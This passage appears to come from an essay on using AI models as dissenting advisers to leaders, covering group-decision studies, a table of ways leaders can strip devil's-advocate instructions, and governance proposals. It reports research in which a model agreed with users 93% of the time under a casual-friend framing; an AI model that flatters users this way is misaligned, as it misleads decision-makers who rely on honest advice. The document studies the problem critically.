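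Lee and colleagues studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one less powerful "junior". In one version, a model regularly questioned the majority's view, which improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. In another, the junior could also send objections privately to the model, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. One possible reason is that a junior who sees the seniors dismiss a disguised objection learns how they would have reacted if the junior had raised it openly.

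*Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a related experiment in which a junior participant felt less isolated when a model played devil's advocate, because "it wasn't just me who had a different opinion". Another doubted that the extra effort was worthwhile if the decision stayed the same. The model may therefore help most by making it easier for a human dissenter to speak. Nemeth's findings suggest that the model's own objections will carry less weight than the dissenter's, because everyone knows it was told to disagree.

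### When the leader controls the instructions

Most of the human remedies have a machine counterpart, and a determined leader can get around nearly all of them:

| Human remedy | Machine counterpart | How a leader can get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Leader withholds her preference | Neutral question, with no profile of her | State her view or restore the profile |
| Separate groups and outside experts | Models from different developers, consulted separately | Keep only the answer she likes |
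| Multiple advocacy | Models with opposing briefs and equal information, supervised by a person | Give her side the better brief |
| Devil's advocate | Model told to argue against the plan | Delete the instruction |
| Review department | Tests run by staff outside her office | Ignore the results or close the department |
| Code of conduct | Developer's published rules and training | Switch to another model |
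| Written worst cases and judgement of reasoning | Required worst-case estimate and a reversed-view test | Leave out the requirement |

Remedies for flattery among human advisers also depend on the leader, as Ball's experience shows, but a leader can change a chatbot's instructions in seconds. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with users 93% of the time on the topics chosen to test sycophancy when its instructions framed the conversation as one with a casual friend. It agreed 5% of the time with no such framing and 2% of the time when the instructions called it an expert giving an honest assessment.

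A leader cannot retrain a commercial model by rewriting her prompt, so good model training offers more lasting protection than careful prompting. She can still choose a competitor's product, and a government can commission its own. Kwik argues that developers can never fully remove sycophancy through design, so armed forces also need to train users and adopt procedures that limit the damage.

An AI adviser is very useful to a leader who wants objections, because she can easily ask it for the case against every plan and it has no career to protect. But when a human adviser risks his career to oppose a plan, the leader has reason to think he means it. The model's objections don't give her that reason, because it has nothing at stake when it disagrees.

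Many leaders want honest advice in general but resent particular objections. Such a leader can set the model's instructions before she has a favourite plan, then give control of them to someone else in a role like that of George's custodian. A company's board could require finance staff to have a model argue against every large acquisition, using the same facts, and to send its case directly to the directors. An executive in Kim's position could still ask ChatGPT for a more convenient plan, but the directors would already have read the objections.
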